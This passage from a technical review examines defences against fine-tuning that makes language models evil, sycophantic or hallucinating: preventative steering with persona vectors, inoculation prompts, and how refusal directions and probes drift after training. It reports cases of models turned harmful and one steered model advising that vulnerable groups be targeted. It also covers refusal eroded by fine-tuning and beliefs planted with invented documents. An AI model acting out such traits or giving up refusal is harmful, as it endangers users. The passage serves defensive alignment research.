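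Both methods worked in the comparison by Grant and colleagues. Fine-tuning on the most evil data raised the average evil score from 0.0 to 91.7 without a defence, but only to 33.3 with preventative steering and 31.6 with inoculation prompts. For the inoculation result, they drew one of three prompts at random for each example; a single fixed prompt held the score to 1.7. Irrelevant additions hardly lowered the score, which stayed at 98% of its undefended value with a random vector of the same length and at 95% with neutral instructions.

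To compare the two methods fairly, they looked for strengths at which both interfered equally with learning a harmless habit. They rewrote the evil responses in capital letters and measured how much the model learned to capitalize, which requires no judge. Without a defence, 99.4% of letters were capitals. With the settings above, this fell to 50.8% for steering and 54.8% for inoculation.

The two methods differed when the model was already evil. Continued training on evil data ended 61.0 points lower with steering than without a defence, while the three inoculation prompts made a difference of only 0.7 points. This difference in behaviour, which was found without measuring anything along v, needs an explanation.

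### The gradient cosine

The explanation uses gradients. For an activation h, the gradient of the loss, written ∇L, lists how much the loss would change if each number in h increased slightly. It points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Because training lowers the loss, −∇L is the direction in which training would move the activation if it could adjust activations directly. The gradient cosine compares this direction with the persona vector:

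C = average over tokens of cos(−∇L, v)

A positive C means the data push the activations towards "evil", and a negative C means the data push them away. Grant and colleagues call these signals amplifying and attenuating, respectively. They measured C on 200 evil training examples before any fine-tuning.

| Present while the model processes the examples | C along the "evil" vector |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.0122 |
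| "Evil" vector, ε = 2 | −0.0214 |
| Evil inoculation prompts | 0.0023 |
| Neutral prompts | 0.0145 |

Steering reversed the push towards evil, while inoculation reduced it to almost nothing. This seems to explain why only steering could substantially reduce evil that was already there.

The cosines are tiny. Activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.017, positive or negative. A cosine of 0.0122 at a single token would mean little, but an average of 0.0122 over thousands of tokens can still reflect a consistent push. The average along a random direction was close to zero.

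Another complication is that training changes weights, and the activations change only as a result. For one small step of plain gradient descent, with step size η, the activation at token t moves by approximately

Δhₜ ≈ −η Σₛ JₜJₛᵀ∇ₛL

The sum runs over all tokens s, and the matrix Jₜ describes how the activation at token t responds to each weight. The movement at one token therefore depends on the gradients at every token. The matrices can also change the direction of those gradients, so a push along v may not produce an equal movement along v.

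The researchers took single training steps with and without each defence and measured how the activations moved. At layer 20, steering turned the movement away from the "evil" vector for all 100 examples, and inoculation did so for 93%. The gradient cosine is therefore a rough but usable guide to how the activations move at the start of training.

### Why any added vector changes the push along itself

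Part of the change from 0.0122 to −0.0214 would occur with almost any vector. Steering adds the same εv at every token, so if the model and the data are held fixed, the loss depends only on ε. The chain rule then gives

dL/dε = Σₜ ∇ₜL · v

The left side is the slope of the loss with respect to steering strength. The right side adds up the gradient's components along v, so the total push towards v is the negative of this slope. The push is towards v if slightly more of v would lower the loss, and away from v if slightly less would.

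Writing L′ for the slope and L″ for its rate of change, the effect of adding the vector on the total push is

push(ε) − push(0) = −[L′(ε) − L′(0)] = −∫₀^ε L″(s) ds

The push therefore moves away from v whenever the loss curve bends upwards, on average, between 0 and ε. Most directions should meet this condition if ε is large enough, because strongly disturbing a trained model's activations makes it predict text worse.

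For example, if the loss is the parabola L₀ + k(ε − m)²/2, where k is the curvature and m is the amount of the vector that best fits the data, then the push is k(m − ε). Suppose m is 0.75 for a trait vector and 0 for a random one.

| Vector | Push at ε = 0 | Push at ε = 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | +0.75k | −1.25k | −2k |
| Random | 0 | −2k | −2k |

The change is the same for both vectors, but the starting point differs. Before anyone added a vector, the data pushed towards only the trait vector.

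The measurements by Grant and colleagues fit this explanation. A random vector with the length of the "evil" vector shifted the gradient along its own axis more than the "evil" vector did. For the "evil" vector, the loss was lowest at ε = 0.75, and C changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The match is only approximate because C averages cosines, so tokens with tiny gradients count as much as tokens with large ones. In all 44 combinations of vector, data and prompt tested, C changed sign within 0.41 of the strength that minimized the loss.

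The shift is not logically necessary, as one exception shows. With a vector for speaking Spanish, C was −0.0923 at ε = 1.5, 0.0015 at ε = 2 and −0.0534 at ε = 3. As ε increased, the loss briefly stopped rising near ε = 2, so the push almost vanished, as the equation predicts. Steering at that strength still prevented the model from learning to speak Spanish.

Saying that adding the "evil" vector makes training push against it is therefore a poor explanation of the defence. The same would be about as true of a random vector, but adding the random vector left 98% of the evil in place.

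### The push that was already there

Empirically, the evil data already pushed the model along the "evil" direction, rather than a random one, before anyone added the vector. This was likely but not guaranteed, since the vector points from ordinary responses towards evil ones and the training data consist of evil responses. For sycophancy in the same model, C started at −0.0013, so there was no push for steering to reverse. Steering still lowered the sycophancy score after training from 94.2 to 37.1.

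The loss measurements also count against the vaccine explanation, at least at the usual strength. If the vector supplied what is needed to fit the data, the examples should be easier to predict with it than without it.

| Present while the model processes the examples | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 3.703 |
| "Evil" vector, ε = 2 | 3.968 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |
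| Evil inoculation prompts | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 |

Inoculation prompts made the examples easier to predict, as Tan and colleagues' explanation implies, but the "evil" vector made them harder to predict, about as much as a random vector did. The vector lowered the loss only up to about ε = 1, yet the defence kept improving at higher strengths, with the final evil score falling from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. At these higher strengths, the vector adds more than is needed to fit the data, and training compensates by moving the model in the opposite direction.

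Even that describes only part of what steering does to the gradient. Grant and colleagues subtracted the gradient without the vector from the gradient with it and looked for the main directions in the differences. One direction accounted for 65.2% of their squared size, but its cosine with the "evil" vector was 0.254. From this they calculated that at most about 8% of the total change lies along the "evil" vector.

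Another experiment tested whether an inoculation prompt acts simply as a steering vector. The researchers averaged how the prompts shifted the activations at each layer, then added those shifts during training in place of the prompts. The shifts defended well, with a final evil score of 13.0. But the gradients they produced were less similar to the gradients under the prompts (an average cosine of 0.43) than the gradients with no defence were (0.67). Similar success in preventing evil is therefore weak evidence that two methods work the same way.

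### Forcing the direction of the gradient

The strongest evidence that the "evil" direction matters comes from changing the gradient during training. Let g = −∇L be the push at one token, v̂ the "evil" vector scaled to length 1, and s = g · v̂ the component of the push along it. Grant and colleagues replaced g with one of the following at every token and at the output of all 28 layers:

- **Attenuate:** g − s v̂ − |s| v̂, so that the component always points away from evil
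- **Amplify:** g − s v̂ + |s| v̂, so that it always points towards evil
- **Neutralize:** g − s v̂, so that there is no component along the vector

They trained for one pass over the evil data instead of the usual three, so the unmodified scores differ from those given earlier.

| Defence | Direction changed | Unmodified | Attenuate | Amplify | Neutralize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Evil" | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
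| None | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Preventative steering | "Evil" | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Preventative steering | Random | 23.6 | 31.0 | 27.8 | 20.8 |
| Inoculation prompting | "Evil" | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the push to point away from evil almost completely prevented the model from becoming evil, while doing the same along a random direction had no real effect. Amplifying the push made a model evil even when the training data were harmless, with a score of 97.7 compared with 0.0 without amplification. No vector was added in these undefended runs, so the arithmetic of adding one plays no part in the results.

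The rightmost column shows a limit of this explanation. When the researchers removed the natural push along the "evil" vector, the undefended model became about as evil as before (89.6 against 90.0), so that push is not necessary for learning the trait. The matrices in the formula for Δhₜ may turn pushes in other directions into movement along v, or the model may become evil without moving along v at all. Measuring the neutralized model's final projection onto v would help distinguish these possibilities.

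Removing the component weakened preventative steering, raising the score from 23.6 to 43.2, but most of the defence remained. The increase is well beyond the effect of changes along a random direction, which moved the score by up to 7.4 points. Inoculation did not depend on the component.

Attenuation is also much harsher than steering. In ordinary training, some tokens push towards the vector and others push away, and the two largely cancel. Forcing every token to push the same way removes that cancellation. Three passes of attenuation moved the average projection on the "evil" vector from −22.8 to −859.8, and the model produced only gibberish. Even one pass of amplification cut the judge's coherence score from 89.4 to 31.0. The experiments show that a sustained push along this direction can control whether a model becomes evil, but not that steering works mainly because of such a push.

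### What the gradient cosine predicts

Grant and colleagues tested several traits and models and found that a larger shift in C did not go with a stronger defence. It should have if the push along v explained the defence. The table gives trait scores after training.

| Trait and model | No defence | Steering: shift in C | Steering: score | Inoculation: shift in C | Inoculation: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
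| Evil, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.6 | −0.034 | 32.8 | −0.010 | 31.6 |
| Evil, Llama-3.1-8B | 90.9 | −0.068 | 55.8 | −0.010 | 0.9 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3 | −0.053 | 86.0 | −0.003 | 60.7 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9 | −0.075 | 0.0 | −0.038 | 0.0 |
| Spanish, Qwen2.5-7B | 79.2 | 0.000 | 0.0 | −0.003 | 0.9 |

In Llama, steering shifted the gradient about seven times as much as inoculation did but was a much weaker defence. The defence against hallucination was weak even though the gradient shifted a lot, while the defence against Spanish was complete without any shift.

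The replication on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also shows that a vector can fail to represent the trait it is named after. Given the evil instructions, the model refused so consistently that the judge rated none of its 1,000 responses as evil. The resulting vector separated refusals from normal answers. It neither prevented evil when added during training nor produced evil text when used for steering. The researchers then computed a new vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on another model's evil responses. This vector passed the steering test. The behavioural checks revealed the error, which the gradient along the original vector could not have done by itself.

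The cosine did better at predicting what happens when the added vector and the training data concern different traits. In that case the researchers measured C along the vector for the trait in the data rather than the added one, so the chain rule no longer guarantees a shift.

| Trait in the data | Vector added | Lowest C at any layer, ε = 5 | Score without a defence | Score with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
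| Evil | Evil | −0.037 or below | 91.7 | 44.5 (ε = 1.5) |
| Evil | Sycophancy | −0.003 | 91.7 | 81.4 (ε = 5) |
| Sycophancy | Sycophancy | −0.044 | 94.1 | 56.2 (ε = 1.5) |
| Sycophancy | Evil | −0.037 or below | 94.1 | 59.2 (ε = 5) |

The second and fourth rows contain the informative predictions. The cosines implied that the "evil" vector would protect against sycophancy but the sycophancy vector would not protect against evil, and training confirmed both. Nobody could have predicted this asymmetry from the vectors' names, or from the cosine between them, which is the same in both directions.

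Two correct predictions are a small sample, and the fourth row has another possible explanation. In the capital-letters experiment, steering with the "evil" vector at ε = 3 reduced capitalization from 99.4% to 11.5%, so strong steering with this vector also blocks learning unrelated to evil. At ε = 5, it may have blocked sycophancy for the same reason. Adding capitals to the sycophancy data would test this.

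Another prediction succeeded on Qwen3-4B. Before training, the data for pirate speech pushed towards the pirate vector, and steering reversed the push. The data for hallucination already pushed away from the hallucination vector, so there was nothing to reverse. Steering reduced pirate speech from 95.2 to 2.5 but left hallucination at 98.5, compared with 99.2 without a defence. Sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B is an exception, since steering worked there without an initial push. The cosine is useful for deciding which vectors to try first, as the researchers suggest, but it cannot replace testing the trained model.

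### Lower on the "evil" vector, but more evil

After training, Grant and colleagues removed the defences and projected each model's layer 20 activations onto the "evil" vector. The base model is the chat model before any of this fine-tuning.

| Model | Projection relative to the base model | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0.0 |
| Preventative steering | −7.0 | 33.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 | 31.6 |
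| No defence | +5.7 | 91.7 |

The steered model behaves much more evilly than the base model, even though it is the least evil of the four models by projection. The base model scored 0.0 on all the evil questions, with no measurable spread. About 30% of the steered model's responses scored 50 or higher, and one of these advised handling conflicts between groups by targeting the most vulnerable group first.

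The paper describes the steered model as "intrinsically less disposed toward trait expression". That is true compared with the undefended model but, judging by the scores, false compared with the base model. Anyone who defined evil as projection on this vector would conclude that fine-tuning on thousands of evil responses, with steering, had made the model less evil than it was originally.

The low projection has a simpler explanation. Throughout training, 2v was added to the model's activations, which was more than it needed to fit the data. Training therefore lowered the model's own activations along v to compensate, and they stayed lower after the researchers removed the vector. The gradients support this. By the end of training, C was close to zero with the vector present (−0.0040), but without it C had risen from 0.0122 to 0.0308, so the evil data now pushed the model towards v more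 strongly than they had originally. If this explanation is right, a model trained with a random vector should also end up lower along that vector, even though it becomes almost as evil as an undefended model.

The two columns are also based on different texts. The researchers measured projections while the models processed evil training examples, but judged the models on their answers to new questions. Projecting those answers would give a fairer comparison. It would still be inconclusive, because in the test of evil against dread, gloomy but harmless text also projected strongly on a vector built by the same recipe.

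The behaviour depends on context, and a single projection does not capture this dependence. The researchers trained all the models with a short system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, and used the same prompt in the tests that produced the scores above. When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 and the inoculated model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's fell by only 6.7 points. Some of the evil behaviour remaining in the two defended models was evidently tied to the training prompt.

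Projection and behaviour sometimes agree. In the experiments that combined evil and sycophancy, models with lower projections on a trait's vector also tended to score lower on the trait. But all the steered models in that comparison had trained with some added vector, so the agreement does not make them comparable with a base model that never compensated for one.

### Effects on refusal

Measuring a model along a trait's vector also gives little information about what else the training changed. Early checks for side effects focused on general ability. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (Chen and Arditi, 2025), the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it more prone to hallucinate. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level. The model then answered 79% of questions about the new facts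 correctly, compared with 93% without steering and 37% when the vector was instead subtracted after training. Preventative steering also barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, reported side effects that such tests had missed. They fine-tuned three models on data that instil hallucination or sycophancy, and added the matching persona vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. A classifier built for HarmBench scored the responses, so this measure did not come from the description used to make the vector.

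| Model, trained on hallucination data | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector affected refusal far more than it affected hallucination. Most of the change in refusal occurred at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, where all three models still had hallucination scores above 96. A researcher who measured only hallucination would have concluded that steering at these strengths did almost nothing. MMLU scores would not have revealed the change in refusal either, since they changed little as the strength increased.

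The change was mostly an improvement, but from a poor baseline. Without steering, models trained on hallucination data complied with many more harmful requests than models trained on sycophancy data. For Llama, the rates were 61% and 8%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination data had eroded refusal and that steering largely counteracted this. The models learned to hallucinate almost as well with steering as without it, so a general failure to learn from the data would not explain the result. The vector may overlap with directions involved in refusal. Measuring the overlap directly, and repeating the training with a random vector of the same length, would test this.

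Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with the unsafe prompts in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In the larger Qwen model, compliance on HarmBench started and ended at 48%, but on XSTest it rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The drops of 39 to 85 points under hallucination steering are much less likely to be noise, since they appeared in all three models and a second safety test, StrongREJECT, showed the same downward trend.

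## When fine-tuning changes the direction itself

After preventative steering, a model had a lower projection onto the "evil" vector than the chat model it started from, although it behaved worse. Grant and colleagues computed the vector on one version of the model and applied it unchanged to the others. But fine-tuning changes the weights that produce the activations, so a direction that captured a concept before training may not capture it afterwards. The projection can then fall for reasons largely unrelated to how much of the concept remains.

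### Three reasons for a lower projection

Write an activation as

h = a + c d̂

where d̂ is the unit vector along which the model represents the concept, c is how strongly the concept is present, and a is everything else. Its projection on a fixed unit vector v̂ is

h · v̂ = a · v̂ + c cos θ

where θ is the angle between d̂ and v̂. If researchers estimated v̂ well on the original model, θ starts near zero. After fine-tuning, the projection can fall because c has shrunk, because θ has grown, or because a has moved against v̂.

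In a toy model, each activation is a pair of numbers, the fixed direction is (1, 0), and the examples in each group vary around that group's average with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction.

| What training did | Average with the concept | Average without it | Projections on the fixed direction | AUROC on the fixed direction | Gap along a re-estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
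| Nothing | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 4 and 0 | 0.92 | 4 |
| Halved the strength of the concept | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 0.76 | 2 |
| Rotated the concept by 60 degrees | (2, 3.46) | (0, 0) | 2 and 0 | 0.76 | 4 |
| Moved every activation by (−2, 0) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2 and −2 | 0.92 | 4 |

All three changes halve the projection of examples with the concept, from 4 to 2, but only the first weakens the concept. The rotation moves part of the concept onto the second number. The original direction then gives half its earlier reading, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, while a direction that has rotated with the concept still gives 4. The constant move preserves the ranking of examples, so the AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold of 2, halfway between the original groups, catches 50% of the examples with the concept after the move, down from 84%.

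Real training can mix all three. A direction can also turn without any loss along its old axis, so the angle between the old and new directions is a poor measure of that loss. For example, if training changes the average with the concept from (4, 0) to (4, 2.8), the difference in means rotates by 35 degrees, but its projection on (1, 0) is still 4.

The measurements in the table also don't show whether later layers respond to the concept. Fine-tuning could leave the activations at one layer unchanged but cause later layers to stop responding to the concept. Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a model uses the concept less.

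### What a re-estimated direction assumes

Recomputing the direction on each version of the model accounts for rotation and constant shifts, but it yields a direction even if training has erased the concept. A difference in means exists for any two sets of examples, so the subtraction would then return whatever else distinguishes the two halves of the contrast set, and researchers would probably still label the result with the concept's name.

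Suppose the examples with a concept are also slightly blunter than those without it, and a third number measures bluntness, so the difference in means is (4, 0, 1). If fine-tuning erases the concept completely, the new difference is (0, 0, 1). This new direction still partly separates the groups, and its cosine with the old one is 0.24. Someone who compared only the two directions would report that training had rotated the concept by 76 degrees, even though training had erased it.

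Fine-tuning is especially likely to change persona vectors, because the model under study writes the responses in the contrast set. A model that has learned to refuse instructions to show the trait will produce a different contrast set. This happened with Qwen3-4B, whose "evil" vector turned out to separate refusals from ordinary answers.

Researchers who keep the direction they estimated before fine-tuning may conclude that the model has lost a concept when the concept's direction has only rotated. Re-estimating the direction avoids this, but the new direction may measure a different feature that still separates the examples. It helps to test both directions on the same texts. If the old direction does nearly as well as the new one on the trained model, rotation has had little effect on the old direction's performance. If only the new one works, the concept may have rotated or the new direction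 may measure something else, and more tests are needed to tell which.

### Old probes on new models

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) made this comparison for four base models. The probes were logistic regressions that separated safe from unsafe requests in XSTest, where both kinds contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). Each base model had two successors: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning on 800,000 samples curated with the larger model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the results for distillation, including the angle between the base model's difference in means and the distilled model's.

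| Base model | Angle | Old probe, base model | Old probe, distilled model | New probe, distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |

The probes' AUROC hardly changed despite rotations of more than 30 degrees. For the chat models, the rotation was 17 to 34 degrees, and the change in AUROC ranged from −0.006 to +0.027. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

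The algebra above predicts a somewhat larger loss. If the two groups are round clouds of equal spread, projecting them on a direction at angle θ shrinks the distance between their averages by cos θ and leaves the spread alone. An AUROC converts to a distance, in units of the spread, by

d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dividing the old probe's d′ on the distilled model by the new probe's d′ gives the share of the available separation that the old probe keeps. The angles predicted 82% to 86%, but the old probes kept 88% to 98%. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, as in the toy example where the direction turned by 35 degrees at no cost. This is a tentative explanation of four numbers, and the chat models did not show a consistent pattern.

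A more important result for explanations of training is that distillation rotated 38 control directions by similar amounts. These were built in the same way, but from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from dividing the prompts' topics into two arbitrary groups, and the other three from whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalized word after the first, or was longer than the median. "Distillation rotated the model's representation of harm by 30 degrees" is thus accurate but misleading on its own, since the same would be true of prompt length.

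The angle also depends on how the activations are scaled. Tsatsos divided each of the activation's numbers by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions, because a few of those numbers are very large and would otherwise dominate the cosine. Without this step, the average cosine for the 32-billion-parameter model was 0.976 (13 degrees) instead of 0.861 (31 degrees).

The probes' thresholds transferred less well than their rankings. A second test took both safe and unsafe requests from OR-Bench, another benchmark of needless refusals, whose safe requests merely sound harmful. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of these safe requests in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. Yet their AUROC on the benchmark changed by no more than 0.042. Shifting every score by the same amount would have roughly this effect. Someone who looked only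 at how many requests the probes flagged would conclude that the distilled models had come to represent harmless requests as dangerous.

Successful transfer also doesn't show that the direction was named accurately. On OR-Bench, the base models' probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, while a classifier that used only the text of the prompts scored 0.640. Some of what transferred between models was probably a response to alarming wording.

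### A larger rotation in a vision model

An image model provides a more extreme case. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) studied a vision model before and after fine-tuning it to recognize individual gorillas. The training data labelled each animal's identity but not its sex, yet probes predicted sex from the activations about equally well before and after fine-tuning. The peak AUROC in the fine-tuned model was 0.91, on gorillas held out from both fine-tuning and probe training.

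The cosine between the probe directions before and after fine-tuning was about 0.95 in the first layer but fell to 0.25 in the last. Nolting and colleagues point out that a low cosine does not prove that the directions function differently, so they also tested each probe on the other model's activations. The probes transferred well through most of the network but poorly near the output. They conclude that fine-tuning reorganized an existing representation of sex near the output rather than creating a new one.

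Comparing separately trained probes somewhat exaggerates the rotation, because two probes can differ even when the underlying direction is the same. In the distilled language models, the cosines between old and new probe weights were 0.67 to 0.77, lower than the 0.82 to 0.86 for differences in means. Some of the decline to 0.25 may have the same cause. But the poor transfer near the output is evidence of a real change there, which the cosine alone could not establish.

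### Does refusal fail because its direction drifts?

Some researchers go further and treat rotation as a cause of changed behaviour. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models for ten passes over a mixture of logical reasoning and ordinary dialogue. Such training can make models comply with harmful requests even if the data contain none. At successive checkpoints, the researchers re-estimated the refusal direction as the difference in means between malicious and benign instructions.

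The direction drifted steadily away from its original position in all three models, and most sharply during the first pass. In the Llama models the drift tended to increase with depth, while in Qwen2 it was most pronounced in the middle layers. Du, Fan and colleagues suspected that this was one reason the models became less safe. To test the idea, they added a penalty to the loss:

L = L_prediction + α Σ |r̂ · hₜ − r̂ · h₀|

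Here r̂ is the original refusal direction, and h₀ and hₜ are the activations for the same training token before training and at step t. The sum runs over layers and response tokens. With α at 0.1 or 0.2, the penalty reduced both the drift and the unsafe responses without hurting task performance. Raising α to 1 or 2 made the models even safer, but they learned the tasks less well.

The researchers take this as strong support for their explanation. However, the penalty discourages changes in each training example's projection on the original refusal direction, not changes in the direction itself, and so keeps the trained model closer to the original in general. Comparing it with an equally strong penalty along a random direction would show how much of the benefit comes from refusal in particular.

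Part of the reduction in drift is also a matter of arithmetic. Let d₀ and d₁ be the differences in means before and after training. If the projections of both halves of the contrast set on r̂ stayed exactly where they were, then r̂ · d₁ would equal ‖d₀‖, and the cosine between the old and new directions would be

cos θ = ‖d₀‖ / ‖d₁‖

Under that condition, the direction could rotate only by adding a component perpendicular to its original direction. The penalty applied to training examples, so the equality would hold only approximately for the contrast set. Still, one would expect such a penalty to reduce rotation, whether or not rotation causes unsafe behaviour.

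### Similar rotations, opposite behaviour

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, give a strong reason to doubt that the amount of drift explains the loss of refusal. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on three tasks in succession: writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. In some runs they mixed in 500 safety examples (350 harmful requests and 150 benign ones).

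They used these examples in two ways. One trained the model to produce the supplied answers, which refused the harmful requests and helped with the benign ones. The other trained it to keep the same output scores for every token as the original model had on those examples. After each task, they re-estimated the refusal direction from 112 harmful and 112 harmless prompts, removed it from the model, and counted how many refusals disappeared on 60 other harmful prompts. The table gives results after the last task, averaged over three task orders.

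| Model and training | Cosine with original direction | Harmful prompts refused | Refusals stopped by removing the re-estimated direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 1.000 | 72% | 42% |
| Mistral, tasks only | 0.737 | 15% | −29% |
| Mistral, supplied answers | 0.718 | 99% | 19% |
| Mistral, original scores | 0.976 | 70% | 32% |
| Llama, original | 1.000 | 97% | 69% |
| Llama, tasks only | 0.891 | 64% | 65% |
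| Llama, supplied answers | 0.827 | 100% | 6% |
| Llama, original scores | 0.995 | 98% | 71% |

(The negative figure means that removing the direction slightly increased refusals. The model refused only about nine of the 60 prompts to begin with, so this represents a few prompts.)

Training on the tasks alone and training with the supplied answers rotated Mistral's refusal direction by almost the same amount, with cosines of 0.737 and 0.718 with the original direction. Yet the model trained on the tasks alone refused 15% of harmful prompts, while the one trained with the supplied answers refused 99%. Drift away from the original direction therefore cannot by itself explain why a model stopped refusing. One rotation could still weaken refusal while another of the same size strengthens it, because the cosine doesn't show which way the direction rotated.

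Preserving the refusal direction did not make a model safe either. The Mistral model trained to match the original scores kept the direction nearly intact, but it still complied with 46.7% of HarmBench's harmful requests, compared with 52.1% for the original model. The model trained on the supplied answers complied with 1.0%, but it also refused 28.0% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 4.8%.

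The Llama results show that re-estimating a direction can miss a large drop in how much refusal depends on it. After training with the supplied answers, the new direction had a cosine of 0.827 with the old one, and the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts was still 91% of its original length. By these two measures, the representation of refusal had changed only moderately. But removing the old direction from the original model had stopped 69% of refusals, while removing the new one stopped only 6%.

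There are several possible reasons. The model may have learned to refuse through other directions, which would not be surprising, since Joad and colleagues found many different refusal directions within one model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also kept the layer and token fixed, and the best choice of either may have changed. Finally, the harmful prompts came from OR-Bench and the harmless ones from XSTest, so the direction could partly reflect differences in wording between the two benchmarks.

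### Steering with the old vector and the new one

Removing only the re-estimated direction doesn't show whether the old one still works. Steering the trained model with both directions would be a better test. It would suit a case from *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), a study by the interpretability company Goodfire of what preference data teach a model.

Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO on a public set of preference pairs called Dolci. Some of the preferred responses complied with unsafe requests, and the model scored lower on a safety test after DPO. In one example, the model refused an unsafe request and redirected the user before DPO, but afterward it largely followed the request and added disclaimers.

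Any of the three explanations could produce this change along with a lower projection on the old refusal vector, but steering would partly distinguish them. If the old and new vectors restore refusal equally well, later layers still respond to the old direction, and DPO has probably reduced how strongly unsafe requests activate it. If only the new vector restores refusal, rotation is more likely. If neither does, the later layers may have stopped responding, or neither vector may capture refusal in the trained model.

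In a related experiment, Bhalla and colleagues used vectors from one model to steer another. They planted traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence by rewriting 5% of the data for both stages of training. They computed difference-in-means vectors on a model trained without the altered data, then used them to steer the affected model during DPO so that it would not learn the traits. Steering substantially reduced the traits in the final responses, though some more than others. This is good evidence that the vectors are useful tools on a model with a different training history, but it does not show that a given projection means the same thing in both models.

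### Belief probes and the limits of a ranking check

Researchers are also starting to use fixed probes to measure what fine-tuning has made a model believe. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented documents, such as descriptions of a company called Nexus Research and its AI assistant. They wanted to know whether this training also makes a model believe in invented things that the documents never mention.

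They compared training the chat model directly with a method they call grafting, in which they trained the base model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. To measure belief, they fitted probes on the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 true and false statements about cities, numbers, translations and general facts. They then applied the probes unchanged to the trained models on statements such as "Orrenhaus Labs exists in the real world." They also asked the models whether each thing was real or fictional and computed the probability of each answer. The table gives average probabilities of "real" for Qwen3-14B.

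| Measure | Things | Original model | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | Real | 91% | 91% | 92% |
| Asking the model | Made up | 6% | 23% | 60% |
| Fixed probe | Real | 76% | 67% | 60% |
| Fixed probe | Made up | 45% | 48% | 50% |

Both measures show that the gap between real and made-up things shrank, and that it shrank more with direct training. The models' answers indicate that this happened because the models began to treat made-up things as real, while the probe indicates that they mainly stopped treating real things as real.

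A constant move could reconcile the two. Suppose direct training lowered every probe score by the same amount, enough to take real things from 76% to 60%. Undoing that move on the logistic scale would return real things to 76% and put made-up things at about 68%, which is close to the pattern in the answers. (This is a rough calculation, since it treats averages as if they were single scores.)

Nutter and colleagues recognize that training may shift the probe's calibration. To check, they applied the same probes to true and false statements unrelated to the documents and reported the AUROC. Without a system prompt, it was 0.978 for the original Qwen model, 0.949 after grafting and 0.899 after direct training. But AUROC stays the same if every score drops by the same amount, so the check can detect some rotations but not the uniform shift it needs to rule out. Comparing the unrelated statements'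 average scores before and after training would detect such a shift.

A constant move cannot explain the paper's other result. The probe's AUROC for telling real things from fictional and made-up ones fell from 0.84 to 0.75 with grafting and to 0.65 with direct training. But the probe also did worse on the unrelated statements, so a general deterioration of the probe could explain part of the decline. Converting the scores with the formula Tsatsos used gives a rough comparison.

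| Separation kept by the fixed probe | Grafted | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 81% | 63% |
| Real and invented things | 68% | 38% |

The loss on real and invented things is larger than the general loss in both cases, so the documents probably blurred that distinction in particular, but the difference is modest after grafting. In Llama-3.3-70B, the fixed probe separated real from invented things nearly as well after either method (0.83 and 0.82) as before (0.84), even though the directly trained model's answers showed a large rise in belief in invented things. The probe and the answers evidently measure slightly different kinds of belief.

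### Padding can make a probe fail

A probe can stop working even when the model's weights stay the same. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted Gemma 2 2B to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening and so on. They froze the weights and changed only what came with the comment. One method rewrote the instructions, another added trained vectors to the input, and a third supplied trained vectors to the attention mechanism in every layer.

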